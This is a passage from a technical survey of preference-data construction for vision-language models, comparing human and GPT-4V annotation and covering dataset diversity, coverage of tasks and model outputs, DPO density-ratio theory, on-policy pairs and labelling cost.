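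Xiao and colleagues come closer to this in an experiment with LLaVA-1.5, where they replaced their sentence-level feedback with coarser feedback from GPT-4V. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 17.0% with the coarse feedback and 5.3% with the full method, which suggests that finer labels help. But the model also described less of what was in the image with the finer feedback, as coverage on AMBER was 47.3%, compared with 53.6% for the coarse feedback.

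## What human annotation does to the diversity of preference pairs

Several papers on automatic labelling claim that human annotation makes preference data less varied, because people label slowly and so human datasets are small and cover a single problem, usually hallucination. The evidence for this is mixed. Most human datasets are small, but many automatic ones are just as narrow, and much of the variety in both kinds comes from the prompts and responses collected before labelling. The main exception is the variety that comes from differences of opinion between annotators, which a single expert model can't supply.

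### Five kinds of diversity and a way to count them

*UltraFeedback* (2023), which presents a preference dataset for text-only models, treats diversity separately in collecting instructions, sampling responses and annotating them. Distinguishing five kinds of diversity is useful for vision-language models, since a dataset can be varied in one respect and uniform in another.

| Kind of diversity | A dataset without it | What mainly determines it |
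|---|---|---|
| Images and prompts | Every prompt asks for a description of a street photograph | Where the developers get their prompts |
| Responses | One model writes all the responses in a similar style | Which models write the responses |
| Error types | Every rejected response invents an object | The responses, and which errors the labeller notices |
| Criteria | Every label rewards accuracy alone | The labelling instructions |
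| Annotators | One person or one model labels every pair | Who does the labelling |

One way to measure diversity is the effective number of types, which ecologists also use for counting species. If $p_i$ is the share of the dataset that belongs to type $i$, then

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares. Four equally common types give $N = 4$. Two types with shares of 90% and 10% give only $N \approx 1.4$, because almost all of the dataset is one type.

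According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, 41.2% of the human corrections in RLHF-V concern objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10% attributes, 5.3% actions and 6.8% other errors. The effective number of error types is about 4.7 out of a possible 6, so the mix is fairly even, although the dataset has only 1,400 prompts and a single aim, reducing hallucination.

The result depends on how the types are defined. If every correction counted as "hallucination", the effective number of types for RLHF-V would be 1. Comparisons between datasets only make sense when they use the same types.

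### From slow labels to narrow data

Li and colleagues make the most direct argument against human annotation. They attribute RLHF-V's narrow scope to the time human labelling takes, and say their own GPT-4V labels can scale to a wider range of tasks. The argument is that slow labelling keeps human-labelled datasets small, which leads their developers to choose one narrow aim, so the pairs vary little.

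Human labelling is certainly slow. In MM-RLHF, a single question with long answers took an annotator several minutes.

Human annotation is slow and has usually produced small datasets, though enough annotators can produce a large one. Zhang and colleagues report that most human-labelled datasets before theirs had fewer than 10,000 samples. Their own has 120,000 pairs, more than twice as many as DGPref, which specialist models labelled. This is still far fewer than the 399,400 pairs in VLFeedback, which GPT-4V labelled.

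Pair counts also overstate variety, because pairs from the same query share an image and a prompt, and often a response. MM-RLHF has about 30,000 queries, with an average of four pairs per query, and VLFeedback averages almost five pairs per instruction.

The argument that small datasets led to a narrow focus is weaker. If slow labelling were the main reason for focusing on hallucination, automatic datasets should cover more than that, and many don't. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, preference training for vision-language models was originally meant to reduce hallucination, and the methods they list for this purpose include automatic ones, such as HA-DPO and RLAIF-V, as well as ones that use human labels. POVID, an automatic dataset of 17,200 samples, covers only visual faithfulness. DGPref's prompts are eight ways of asking for a detailed image description. *UltraFeedback*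 similarly describes earlier AI feedback for text-only models as limited to specific domains or forms. Developers seem to have concentrated on hallucination because it was the best-known fault of vision-language models, whether the labelling was human or automatic.

A small budget can still be a good reason for a narrow aim. If RLHF-V had spread its 1,400 prompts over 20 tasks, each would have had 70. Zhang and colleagues argue that datasets of this size can hardly cover several media and many types of task. Their argument holds for projects with a few thousand human labels, but the limit comes more from those projects' budgets than from human annotation itself.

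A dataset with a narrow aim can still be varied in some ways. RLHF-V, for example, contains a mix of errors, including miscounts, that came largely from Muffin, the model whose responses the annotators corrected.

### Variety from sampling

The main objection to this argument is that variety comes mostly from the choice of prompts and responses, rather than from who labels them. VLFeedback is broad because Li and colleagues took instructions from many sources, including 20 samples from each task in a large collection of academic datasets, and drew responses from 12 models. GPT-4V labelled the result, but it could also have labelled a dataset of 82,400 requests to describe street photographs.

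Cao and colleagues tested the effect of the images while keeping the labelling method the same. They built a second version of DGPref with photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, instead of Visual Genome, and trained Qwen-VL-Chat on each version. The model trained on the COCO version mentioned a nonexistent object in 11.3% of its descriptions, compared with 8.0% for the model trained on the original. It described 50.3% of the annotated content in AMBER's test images, compared with 54.0% for the model trained on the original and 53.2% for Qwen-VL-Chat before training. Cao and colleagues suggest that Visual Genome's images contain more varied objects and relations.

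Automatic labelling doesn't guarantee varied images. Zhang and colleagues say VLFeedback and the human-labelled LLaVA-RLHF both have limited diversity because they consist mostly of natural images, dialogue and similar material. Li and colleagues describe VLFeedback as comprehensive, and it does include documents and medical images. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a dataset can contain many types of data and still consist mostly of a few. For example, VLFeedback includes prompts about harmful content, but too few for training on the full dataset to make the model noticeably safer.

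### How MM-RLHF chose its 30,000 queries

MM-RLHF is the best test of whether human labelling forces a dataset to be narrow, because its developers set out to make it broad. Zhang and colleagues began with more than 10 million samples, mostly questions about images, from existing collections including VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF, and split multi-turn conversations into single questions. People could not label that many, so the team kept about 30,000 queries.

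Zhang and colleagues sorted the image questions into long, short and multiple-choice. A question that isn't multiple-choice counts as long if GPT-4o's response exceeds 128 characters and as short if it doesn't. The original collection was 12.17% long, 83.68% short and 4.14% multiple-choice. They changed the target ratio to 4:5:1, in the same order.

With the original shares, the effective number of types is

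$$\exp\big(-(0.1217 \ln 0.1217 + 0.8368 \ln 0.8368 + 0.0414 \ln 0.0414)\big) \approx 1.7$$

With shares of 40%, 50% and 10%, the effective number of question types is 2.6 out of a possible 3. The finished dataset has 9,575 long, 12,063 short and 2,125 multiple-choice questions about images, which gives an effective number of 2.5. It also has 4,235 video queries and 1,999 safety queries. If those count as two more types, the effective number for the whole dataset is about 4.0 out of 5.

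Next, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to sort the images into 100 clusters of similar ones, using the first frame of each video. They then drew a random sample from each cluster, with the sample size chosen to meet the target ratio. A cluster with half of all the images would supply about half of the queries in a purely random sample, but only 1% if every cluster supplied the same number. They didn't remove questions with similar wording, because the same question can have a completely different answer when the image changes.

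So a human-labelled dataset can be more evenly mixed than the collection it came from. Labelling all 10 million samples automatically would have left the effective number at 1.7. But the effective number doesn't reflect dataset size. Multiple-choice questions make up about 4% of the 10 million samples, or roughly 400,000, while MM-RLHF has 2,125. A small, balanced dataset represents the types evenly but has fewer examples of each, which could matter for types whose examples vary widely.

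The improvement from 1.7 to 2.6 also depends on dividing questions by length and format. Zhang and colleagues cut back the short questions, which they say represent a broader range of tasks than the others. If the short questions covered 20 equally common tasks, the multiple-choice questions four and the long questions two, the effective number of tasks would fall from about 24 before rebalancing to 17 after. The actual task counts may differ, but balancing a dataset in one respect can make it less balanced in another.

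The clustering left at least one gap, a shortage of very high-resolution images. After training on MM-RLHF, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision scored slightly lower on all three tests of high-resolution and real-world images, for example falling from 48.4% to 47.0% on the English part of MME-RealWorld. A smaller model, InternVL2, improved on two of the three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to this shortage and note that they selected images by similarity, not resolution. Automatic labelling of the same 30,000 queries would have left the same gap, because it came from the sampling method.

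### What annotators add when responses tie

Some of the variety in MM-RLHF comes from annotators rather than sampling, because Zhang and colleagues had them break ties by writing a correct response or inserting an error. To insert an error, annotators gave a wrong option for a multiple-choice question or changed the text of a long answer to include something false.

Li and colleagues discarded tied pairs from VLFeedback. This is reasonable when labels are cheap, but it removes some of the hardest and easiest prompts. If every response to a question fails in the same way, no pair is left from which the trained model can learn the right answer.

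Writing a correct response is most useful when all the models make the same mistake. In one example from MM-RLHF, a question asks about a detail that isn't in the image, and several models answer it anyway. In another, a geometry problem asks for the length of a side without giving enough information, and two models try to solve it. The annotators pointed out what was wrong with questions like these, which further responses from the same models might never have done. A judge model could also write such a response, but only if it noticed the problem, and it may well miss it if it made the same mistake when answering.

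It is less clear that the inserted errors add diversity, because the objection to edited responses in *DT2IT-MRM* applies to them too. People may edit less predictably than a program, but a rejected response in MM-RLHF can still be an altered copy of the chosen one. If annotators mostly change a colour or a number because that is quick, these pairs will also contain fewer types of error than models make on their own.

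### What expert models narrow

A specialist model can only reward or penalise what it can recognise. When Cao and colleagues replaced their object detector with human annotations of 80 object categories, Qwen-VL-Chat's descriptions became less complete. After training on existence claims alone, Qwen-VL-Chat covered 46.1% of the annotated content on AMBER with the human annotations and 53.9% with the detector.

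People made this list, but a detector trained on the same 80 categories would also penalise correct mentions of anything else. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to mention only listed objects.

A specialist system also limits the types of error that affect the labels. DecompGen's labels can reflect at most five types with all five kinds of claim, and only one with existence claims alone. As with LLaVA-1.5, the difference showed on MMHal-Bench, where Qwen-VL-Chat's hallucination rate was 45% with existence claims alone and 34% with all five. Developers can add a specialist for a missing type of error, but only if they know it is missing.

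Judge models are not limited to a fixed list of objects or claims, but a single judge applies the same biases to every pair. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate responses. If so, this bias affects all 399,400 pairs in VLFeedback.

VLFeedback may also have fewer distinct criteria than it lists, because GPT-4V's scores for helpfulness and faithfulness were so similar. For each of the 12 models that wrote responses, the two averages differed by less than 0.3 points, although they ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 across the models. Better models might really be both more helpful and more accurate, so this doesn't prove GPT-4V confused the two. But when two criteria nearly always agree, the labels contain little information about which should take priority when they conflict. Human annotators could also let one rating influence another.

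A developer can vary the criteria without changing the judge. In *Omni-Reward*, GPT-4o received existing preference pairs and wrote instructions describing what a user might want, each favouring one of the two responses. Three other models checked that each instruction was consistent with its label. The resulting dataset has 69,000 pairs, of which about 28,000 involve questions about images and come from RLAIF-V and VLFeedback. In the café example, one instruction might ask for a brief answer and another for every visible detail, so the same two responses could receive opposite labels. This is a good answer to the complaint that a judge model applies only one standard, but the instructions are still GPT-4o's guesses about what different people want.

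### Differences between annotators

Annotators may disagree about whether a dog is under the table, which has one correct answer they can check in the photograph, or about whether a brief description is more helpful than a detailed one, which depends on the reader. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a position paper on language data, argues that disagreements of the second kind reflect the variety of human values and are not annotation errors. It compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, where a narrow choice of respondents can bias the result.

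The Bradley-Terry model can partly capture such a disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer the detailed description of the café and 40% the brief one. If the dataset keeps each person's label, training favours a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which reproduces the split. If one judge model always chooses the detailed description, every label is the same, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. A majority vote among people has the same effect. Even separate labels don't show who disagreed or how strongly, unless the dataset records it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* similarly argues that choosing between two responses hides nuances that ratings preserve better.

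*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) studies how much groups of people differ when they judge images. Its dataset, DIVE, covers text-to-image models, which produce images from text, so raters judged how harmful an image was rather than comparing answers about it. The study recruited 637 people in 30 groups, defined by combinations of gender, three age ranges and five ethnicities. People from 20 to 30 of these groups rated each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs on a five-point scale, for harm to themselves and harm to others.

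Agreement was low overall, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ratings differed partly by demographic group. Rastogi and colleagues estimated a 0.55 probability that a woman would rate harm to herself higher than a man would rate harm to himself. The corresponding figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters and only 0.503 for the youngest and oldest groups. The gaps were smaller when people rated harm to others.

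Combining characteristics such as age and race revealed differences that age alone did not. The team divided the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value of 1 means the group is no more united than the raters as a whole. Raters in the youngest age range scored 1.04, but young Black raters scored 1.39. Balancing a pool only by age would miss this difference.

These effects are real but mostly modest. A probability of 0.57 is close to 0.5, and much of the disagreement must be between individuals in the same group. The team chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed, so people would probably disagree less about ordinary images. There is little reason to expect such group differences on questions of fact, such as where the bicycle is.

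Small differences between rater groups can still change a dataset's labels. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety reviews with five ratings per image, a typical number in practice. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that the remaining raters would have passed, or about 5–6% of the 450 images in the bias category. Reviewers trained in safety policy and two automatic classifiers also missed many of the bias cases that the diverse raters found. Using human annotators is therefore not enough by itself, because a group that follows one set of guidelines can miss the same kinds of cases as a model.

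Most human preference datasets for vision-language models don't aim to capture a variety of opinions. MM-RLHF had more than 50 annotators, but they followed shared guidelines, and eight experts checked their work. For the *Omni-Reward* benchmark, three doctoral students in computer science wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs, and the team discarded 15% of the items because the annotators' preferences conflicted. These are sensible ways to get consistent labels, but they also remove differences of opinion.

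A single expert model can't replace a varied group of annotators. Given one set of instructions, it applies one view to every pair. Asking it repeatedly may produce different answers, but this variation comes from random sampling and doesn't necessarily reflect how people differ. Developers can ask a model to answer as a member of a particular group, and Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model. Giving the model demographic details raised the rank correlation between its ratings and those of the human groups from 0.024 to 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. Adding examples of human ratings didn't improve it further.

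The correlation rose by a similar amount for every ethnicity, age range and gender, so the longer prompt may have helped Gemma rate harm in general without teaching it how the groups' views differ. Gemma was a small model, and stronger ones may do better, but to find out, developers would need ratings from the people the model is supposed to imitate.

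## Coverage of tasks, errors and the model's own outputs

A varied dataset can still leave out something the trained model needs. Suppose a preference dataset contains 20 equally common types of task, from reading receipts to explaining cartoons, but no counting questions. Its effective number of types is 20, the highest value possible for 20 types, but a model trained on it gets no feedback on questions like "How many people are at the table?" Adding counting as another equally common type would raise the effective number to 21, but adding a task that nobody asks for would raise it by the same amount.

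Diversity depends only on the dataset, while coverage also depends on what the model will have to handle. If $q_i$ is the share of users' questions that belong to type $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of pairs of that type in the dataset, one simple measure is

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{i:\, n_i \ge k} q_i$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of pairs from which the model can learn a task. If a tenth of users' questions involve counting and the dataset has enough pairs for everything else, coverage is 90%. A dataset with only three types of task would do better if those three made up 95% of what users ask. In practice, developers rarely know $k$ or the shares in advance.

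The formula measures task coverage, or how much of the intended work the images and prompts represent. Error coverage is how many of the model's types of error the labels penalise. A dataset can have plenty of counting questions and still have poor error coverage of counting, either because every response gives the correct count or because the labeller can't count. Coverage of the model's own outputs is how far the dataset contains the responses that the trained model would give. If the rejected responses give the count as seven people where the trained model tends to answer three, the dataset covers counting and miscounts but doesn't include this model's mistake.

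Some methods cover only kinds of error chosen in advance. *FGAIF* (2024), by Jing and Du, trains a separate reward model for each of three kinds of hallucination: nonexistent objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations. Its experiments remove one reward model at a time. Without the reward model for relations, no part of the training targets errors such as placing a bicycle on the wrong side. The existence-only version of DecompGen had the same limitation.

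### A direct comparison of human and GPT-4V data

The claim that human annotation limits coverage rests largely on one experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO on the 1,400 human corrections in RLHF-V. For comparison, they randomly sampled 1,400 prompts from VLFeedback, the dataset rated by GPT-4V, and paired the highest-ranked response to each prompt with the lowest-ranked. Because both training sets were small, they used fewer training steps than in their main experiments.

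The human corrections reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on the cognition part of MME, which includes arithmetic and code, and on MM-Vet, a test that combines several skills. Li and colleagues attribute these losses to RLHF-V's narrow scope. The GPT-4V rankings clearly raised scores on the perception part of MME and also improved MM-Vet scores, while scores on MME cognition and MMHal-Bench stayed about the same.

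The experiment shows that the two datasets have different effects, but not that the labeller caused the difference, because almost everything else differed too.

| | RLHF-V | VLFeedback sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Partly from an existing dataset, partly written by GPT-4 | Random draw from conversations, documents, medical images and other tasks |
| Responses | Muffin's output and a corrected version | Responses from a pool of 12 models, including GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Chat itself |
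| Difference within a pair | The corrected passages | Everything that separates the best response from the worst |
| What the label rewards | Fewer hallucinations | Helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics |

People could have ranked the VLFeedback responses, and GPT-4V could have corrected Muffin's. The VLFeedback sample also had an advantage unrelated to labelling, because GPT-4V was one of the 12 models in the pool that wrote the responses. If the team drew four models evenly from the pool for each prompt, GPT-4V answered about a third of the prompts, and its high ratings suggest that its response was often the chosen one. Qwen-VL-Chat would then have learned from a stronger model's answers as well as from its judgements.

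Results for another model suggest the opposite. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of preference data on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. It takes most of the figures from the paper on POVID, a method that inserts errors into correct responses.

| Data | MME perception | MME cognition | MM-Vet | Responses with an invented object (CHAIR test) |
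|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,510.7 | 348.2 | 30.5 | 48.8% |
| VLFeedback | 1,432.7 | 321.8 | 31.2 | 40.3% |
| RLHF-V | 1,489.2 | 349.4 | 30.9 | 29.7% |

Here the human corrections left the cognition and MM-Vet scores about the same, while the GPT-4V data lowered both MME scores. Unlike the experiment by Li and colleagues, this comparison didn't match the amounts of data, so it isn't a replication. Still, it shows that a model's other skills can hold up after training on a narrow human dataset and decline after training on a broad automatic one.

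*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a fair test because it uses the same prompts as RLHF-V. LLaVA-1.5 trained on RLHF-V's human feedback mentioned a nonexistent object in 28.5% of its Object HalBench responses. When the model was trained on pairs of its own responses, labelled by an open model, the rate was 10.1%. When human-written responses replaced the model's own as the chosen ones, the rate was 25.7%, almost as high as with RLHF-V's feedback.

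The first two runs still differ in both the labeller and the source of the responses. The third run suggests that the source accounts for most of the difference, since the advantage of automatic labelling nearly disappeared when the chosen responses came from people. A complete test would have people and a judge model label the same pairs, then train the same model on each set of labels.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, had annotators rank text summaries from two models, one trained with human feedback and one with AI feedback, without knowing which model wrote which. The scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence didn't differ significantly. However, the comparison used only 70 examples, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the task involved no images.

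### Losses outside hallucination

If narrow data harms other skills, narrowly aimed automatic datasets should too. Li and colleagues tested the released models for POVID and HA-DPO, both of which start from LLaVA-1.5.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | With POVID | With HA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 1,510.7 | 1,423.9 | 1,502.6 |
| MME cognition | 316.1 | 334.6 | 313.9 |
| MMHal-Bench | 2.42 | 2.69 | 2.24 |
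| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| MathVista, mathematics with images | 26.7 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| MMMU, college-level questions | 35.3 | 34.0 | 34.9 |

Li and colleagues summarise these results as fewer hallucinations but weaker performance on other skills. This summary is partly right for POVID, whose scores fell on perception, mathematics and college-level questions but rose on MME cognition and MM-Vet. It doesn't fit HA-DPO, whose score also fell on MMHal-Bench, the hallucination test. Most of HA-DPO's losses are small enough that they may be noise.

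LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on human labels, shows a pattern similar to POVID's. Compared with the model it started from, its MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.76 to 2.05, while MME perception fell from 1,315.7 to 1,203.3 and MMMU from 33.1 to 30.6. Preference data aimed mainly at reducing hallucination can therefore weaken other skills, whether people or models label it.

MME cognition is a poor guide to these losses. Li and colleagues measured 316.1 for the untrained LLaVA-1.5, while Zhou and colleagues reported 348.2. This 32-point gap for the same model is larger than most of the changes attributed to training. POVID raised the score in the first comparison and lowered it to 325.3 in the second. The drop that Li and colleagues found with RLHF-V would therefore be weak evidence without the accompanying drop on MM-Vet.

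### Dataset size and rare tasks

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen-VL-Chat on increasing fractions of VLFeedback. With less than a fifth of the data, or about 16,500 instructions, the scores on MME and MM-Vet hardly changed. The MM-Vet score was 45.7 before this training and 45.1 with a fifth of the data. It then rose to 49.9 with the full dataset, with no sign of levelling off.

This is hard to reconcile with the direct comparison, in which only 1.7% of the instructions were enough for a clear gain in perception. One possible reason is that the comparison used only the best and worst response to each prompt. The full dataset also includes pairs of similar quality, from which a model may learn less.

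Thin coverage of rare tasks could explain part of the flat stretch. VLFeedback has 687 instructions from about 34 academic tasks, with 20 for each task. A random fifth of the dataset would keep about four instructions per task. A random sample of 1,400 instructions would include only about 12 academic ones, so most of the tasks would have none. But a larger fraction also contains more pairs for the common tasks, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. To separate them, developers would have to compare datasets of the same size with different numbers of tasks.

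VLFeedback has 2,127 instructions designed to draw out harmful or biased answers, but these are only 2.6% of the total, too few to have much effect as part of the full dataset. When Qwen-VL-Chat was trained on the safety pairs alone, its score for resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, rose from 2.14 to 5.31, and its score on questions about race rose from 6.38 to 7.89. Its MME perception score also rose slightly, from 1,439.1 to 1,450.9, so the model didn't become safer by losing its ability to read images.

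Both runs used the same labels, so GPT-4V's judgements were good enough to improve the model once other data no longer outnumbered them. The pairs might also have worked in the full dataset if the team had repeated them or given them more weight. However, the safety test used the same four kinds of task as the training prompts (politics, race, jailbreaks and reading CAPTCHAs), so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of harm.

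### The density ratio

Coverage of a model's own outputs has an exact definition in the theory of reinforcement learning. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, apply it to preference training for text models. With the image $m$ added, let $\mu(y \mid m,x)$ be the probability that the source of the dataset produces response $y$, and $\pi(y \mid m,x)$ the probability that some other model does. The source covers that model if there is a finite number $C$ such that

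$$\max_{m,\,x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid m,x)}{\mu(y \mid m,x)} \le C$$

The fraction is a density ratio. If a model gives a response 10% of the time and the source gives it 1% of the time, the ratio is 10. If the source never gives a response that the model does, no finite $C$ is large enough. The strongest version of the condition, global coverage, requires one $C$ to work for every possible model $\pi$. Song and colleagues use the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the frozen copy in the DPO loss, as the source. Global coverage then holds if $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$.

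DPO needs this condition because its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Suppose $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ nearly always gives one of two descriptions of the café, and the dataset contains only those two.

| Description | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| With a dog under the table | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| With two parrots on the table | 0.0001% | About 0% | 50% |

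Models A and B both make the correct description four times as likely as the one with the dog. The DPO loss compares how far each probability has moved from its starting value, so both models have the same loss. But model B describes parrots half the time, and its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model is about 6.3, compared with 0.2 for model A. DPO's original objective penalises this divergence, but the loss on a fixed dataset doesn't measure it on responses outside that dataset.

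Song and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the reward implied by the DPO model is nearly exact on the covered responses. Without global coverage, a model can fit the data well and still have unlimited divergence. With global coverage, they show that the model's shortfall from the best possible score is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implied reward on the data. Halving this bound requires halving $C$ or reducing $\varepsilon$ to a quarter of its value.

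Online RLHF is less vulnerable to this problem because the model generates new responses during training. Parrots would appear in half of Model B's responses, so the reward model could give those responses low scores and the divergence penalty would apply. If the reward model's scores never exceed $R'$ in absolute value, the divergence from the reference model can't exceed $2R'/\beta$. The data then only has to cover models within that divergence, which is a weaker condition.

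The theorem describes a worst case and doesn't mean that DPO usually leads to parrots. Global coverage is also unrealistic for long responses. The probabilities of all $N$ possible responses add up to one, so the least likely response has a probability of at most $1/N$, and $C$ must be at least $N$. Networks can still do well because they use shared parameters for similar responses. Song and colleagues show that with this sharing, and suitable coverage, DPO can raise the probability of a good response that isn't in the dataset.

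Their method, HyPO, closes part of the gap without more labels. It keeps the DPO loss on the fixed dataset but measures the divergence penalty on fresh responses from the model in training, which neither people nor an expert model need to label. On a text summarisation task, a model with 2.8 billion parameters won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 when trained with HyPO, compared with 44.4% with DPO, and its divergence was 49.0 rather than 69.0.

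### Corrections the model would not have written

The opposite coverage problem arises when the dataset contains good responses that the trained model would almost never give. Suppose a person rewrites a description so thoroughly that the model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing it. Training could raise that chance a million-fold, to one in a million. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected response's probability stayed the same, the preference probability in the DPO loss would rise to 80%. The pair's weight in further training would then fall from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the model would still almost never write the corrected description.

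Yang and colleagues see this as the main weakness of datasets such as RLHF-V and HSA-DPO, in which people or stronger models rewrite faulty responses. They call a response on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold, even if the model didn't write it. A single threshold is difficult to apply to long responses. If a model gives each of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a probability of 80%, the whole response has a probability of about two in ten billion, so in their experiments they averaged over tokens. Across 200 heavily revised responses, ordinary DPO hardly changed the average log-probability.

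OPA-DPO fine-tunes the model before preference training so that GPT-4V's corrections become responses the model might plausibly give. LLaVA-1.5 first answers 4,800 prompts, and GPT-4V, which also sees a reference answer, makes minimal corrections. LLaVA-1.5 is then fine-tuned to reproduce the corrections and the reference answers. The resulting model serves as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO.

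The 7-billion-parameter model hallucinated in 11.6% of its AMBER descriptions with the full method and in 22.6% without the fine-tuning. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 12.8% and 27.5%. Even with half the data, the fine-tuned versions did better than those without fine-tuning did with all of it.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from making the model more likely to produce the corrected answers. Fine-tuning on good answers is useful training in itself, and it lowered the smaller model's AMBER rate from 34.7% to 23.2% before any DPO. DPO then lowered the rate by another 11.6 percentage points, close to the 12.1 points it removed without fine-tuning, so the gains from the two steps were roughly additive on this test. The larger model's results fit this explanation better, since DPO lowered its rate by 4.3 points on its own (from 31.8% to 27.5%) and by 8.6 points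 after fine-tuning (from 21.4% to 12.8%).

### Pairs from the model's own responses

The alternative is to build both the chosen and rejected responses from the model's own outputs. In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data*, Yu and colleagues argue that this is the only way to displace a model's most likely wrong answer. Suppose two people are at a table, and a model asked to count them gives "three" a probability of 60%, "two" 30% and "a pair" 1%. Training it to say "a pair" doesn't help "two" overtake "three". Yu and colleagues' proof covers only correct tokens other than the one in the chosen response, so it doesn't rule out "a pair" itself eventually becoming the most likely answer.

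Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 in two rounds, using prompts from RLHF-V and VLFeedback. In the first round, the chosen responses were reference answers and the rejected ones were the model's own hallucinated responses. In the second, the model wrote five responses to each prompt. A classifier took each response and the correct answer as input and estimated the probability that the response contained a hallucination. The team had trained this classifier on 8,400 responses labelled by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The response with the lowest probability became the chosen one, and the response with the highest became the rejected one. The team dropped a prompt if all five responses contained hallucinations or none did.

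The 7-billion-parameter model mentioned nonexistent objects in 55.0% of its Object HalBench responses before the first round, 48.7% after it and 12.3% after the second. The second round also gave more weight to pairs that were hard for the model to separate, so the team repeated it with ordinary DPO to test the effect of the source of the chosen responses. The rate was 13.7% with the model's own responses and 24.3% with reference answers. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rates were 34% and 48%, respectively.

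Three teams have thus compared outside responses with a closer alternative, and the results on Object HalBench are similar.

| Experiment | Chosen responses from outside | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues, 7B | Human-written: 25.7% | Model's own: 10.1% |
| On-policy study, Yu and colleagues, 7B | Reference answers: 24.3% | Model's own: 13.7% |
| OPA-DPO, Yang and colleagues, 7B | GPT-4V corrections and reference answers: 23.0% | The same, after fine-tuning: 13.0% |
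| OPA-DPO, Yang and colleagues, 13B | GPT-4V corrections and reference answers: 32.7% | The same, after fine-tuning: 16.3% |

All four used versions of LLaVA-1.5, so the effect may be smaller for models that already write more accurate descriptions. Descriptions can also become less complete. On AMBER, the share of an image's annotated content that the smaller model mentioned fell from 51.6% to 48.6% in the on-policy study and to 47.9% with OPA-DPO. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models became more cautious and may omit ambiguous details.

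Pairs built from the model's own responses cover its usual outputs well but can leave out the hardest tasks. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, five attempts will include both a right and a wrong answer about 94% of the time. If it is right only 2% of the time, this happens in fewer than 10% of cases, so the prompt usually yields no pair and is dropped. In the on-policy study, keeping such prompts nearly doubled the amount of data but worsened the results. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 65% with them and 34% without, presumably because many of the chosen responses were themselves hallucinated. But dropping them leaves the model without feedback on the questions it nearly always gets wrong. Correct answers from other sources, such as those MM-RLHF's annotators wrote, can provide that feedback.

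Training a model on its own responses doesn't have to weaken its other skills. In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding*, Zhou and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 build responses sentence by sentence, scoring each sentence by combining the probability the model gave it with its CLIP score. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed each preference pair. After three rounds on about 13,000 prompts, the share of responses with an invented object on the CHAIR test fell from 48.8% to 21.0%. MME perception rose from 1,510.7 to 1,524.2 and MM-Vet from 30.5 to 33.9, although the prompts covered only detailed descriptions and complex reasoning.

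People can also label a model's own responses, as they did for LLaVA-RLHF. But the responses change during training, so labels from the first round gradually stop covering the model's outputs. A classifier or judge model can label a new batch after every round, while annotators would have to start again each time. LLaVA-RLHF avoided this by training a reward model on the human comparisons. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model hallucinated on 68% of MMHal-Bench questions, compared with 61% for LLaVA-1.5 and 30% after training with their classifier. They conclude that classifying responses as hallucinated or clean works better than training a reward model, but their classifier was also built on a newer vision-language model.

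## What a preference pair costs

Labelling new responses after every round of training is practical only if labels are cheap. Labels from models usually are, but published prices are hard to compare because they refer to different things. The cost per label is the price of one judgement. The cost per usable pair also includes judgements that produce no training pair, such as ties. The cost per unit of improvement is the price of a given change in the trained model, such as a drop of one percentage point in its hallucination rate.

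### VLFeedback's price and the human price

Li and colleagues paid an average of $0.0003 for GPT-4V to rate one response on one criterion. With three criteria and four responses per instruction, each instruction cost $0.0003 × 3 × 4 = $0.0036, which they round to $0.004. At that price, the whole dataset of 82,400 instructions cost about $330. Each instruction yielded 4.8 usable pairs on average, so a pair cost less than $0.001. However, pairs from the same instruction share responses, so if GPT-4V misjudges one response, the mistake can affect all three pairs that contain it. The six possible pairs therefore carry less information than six separate comparisons.

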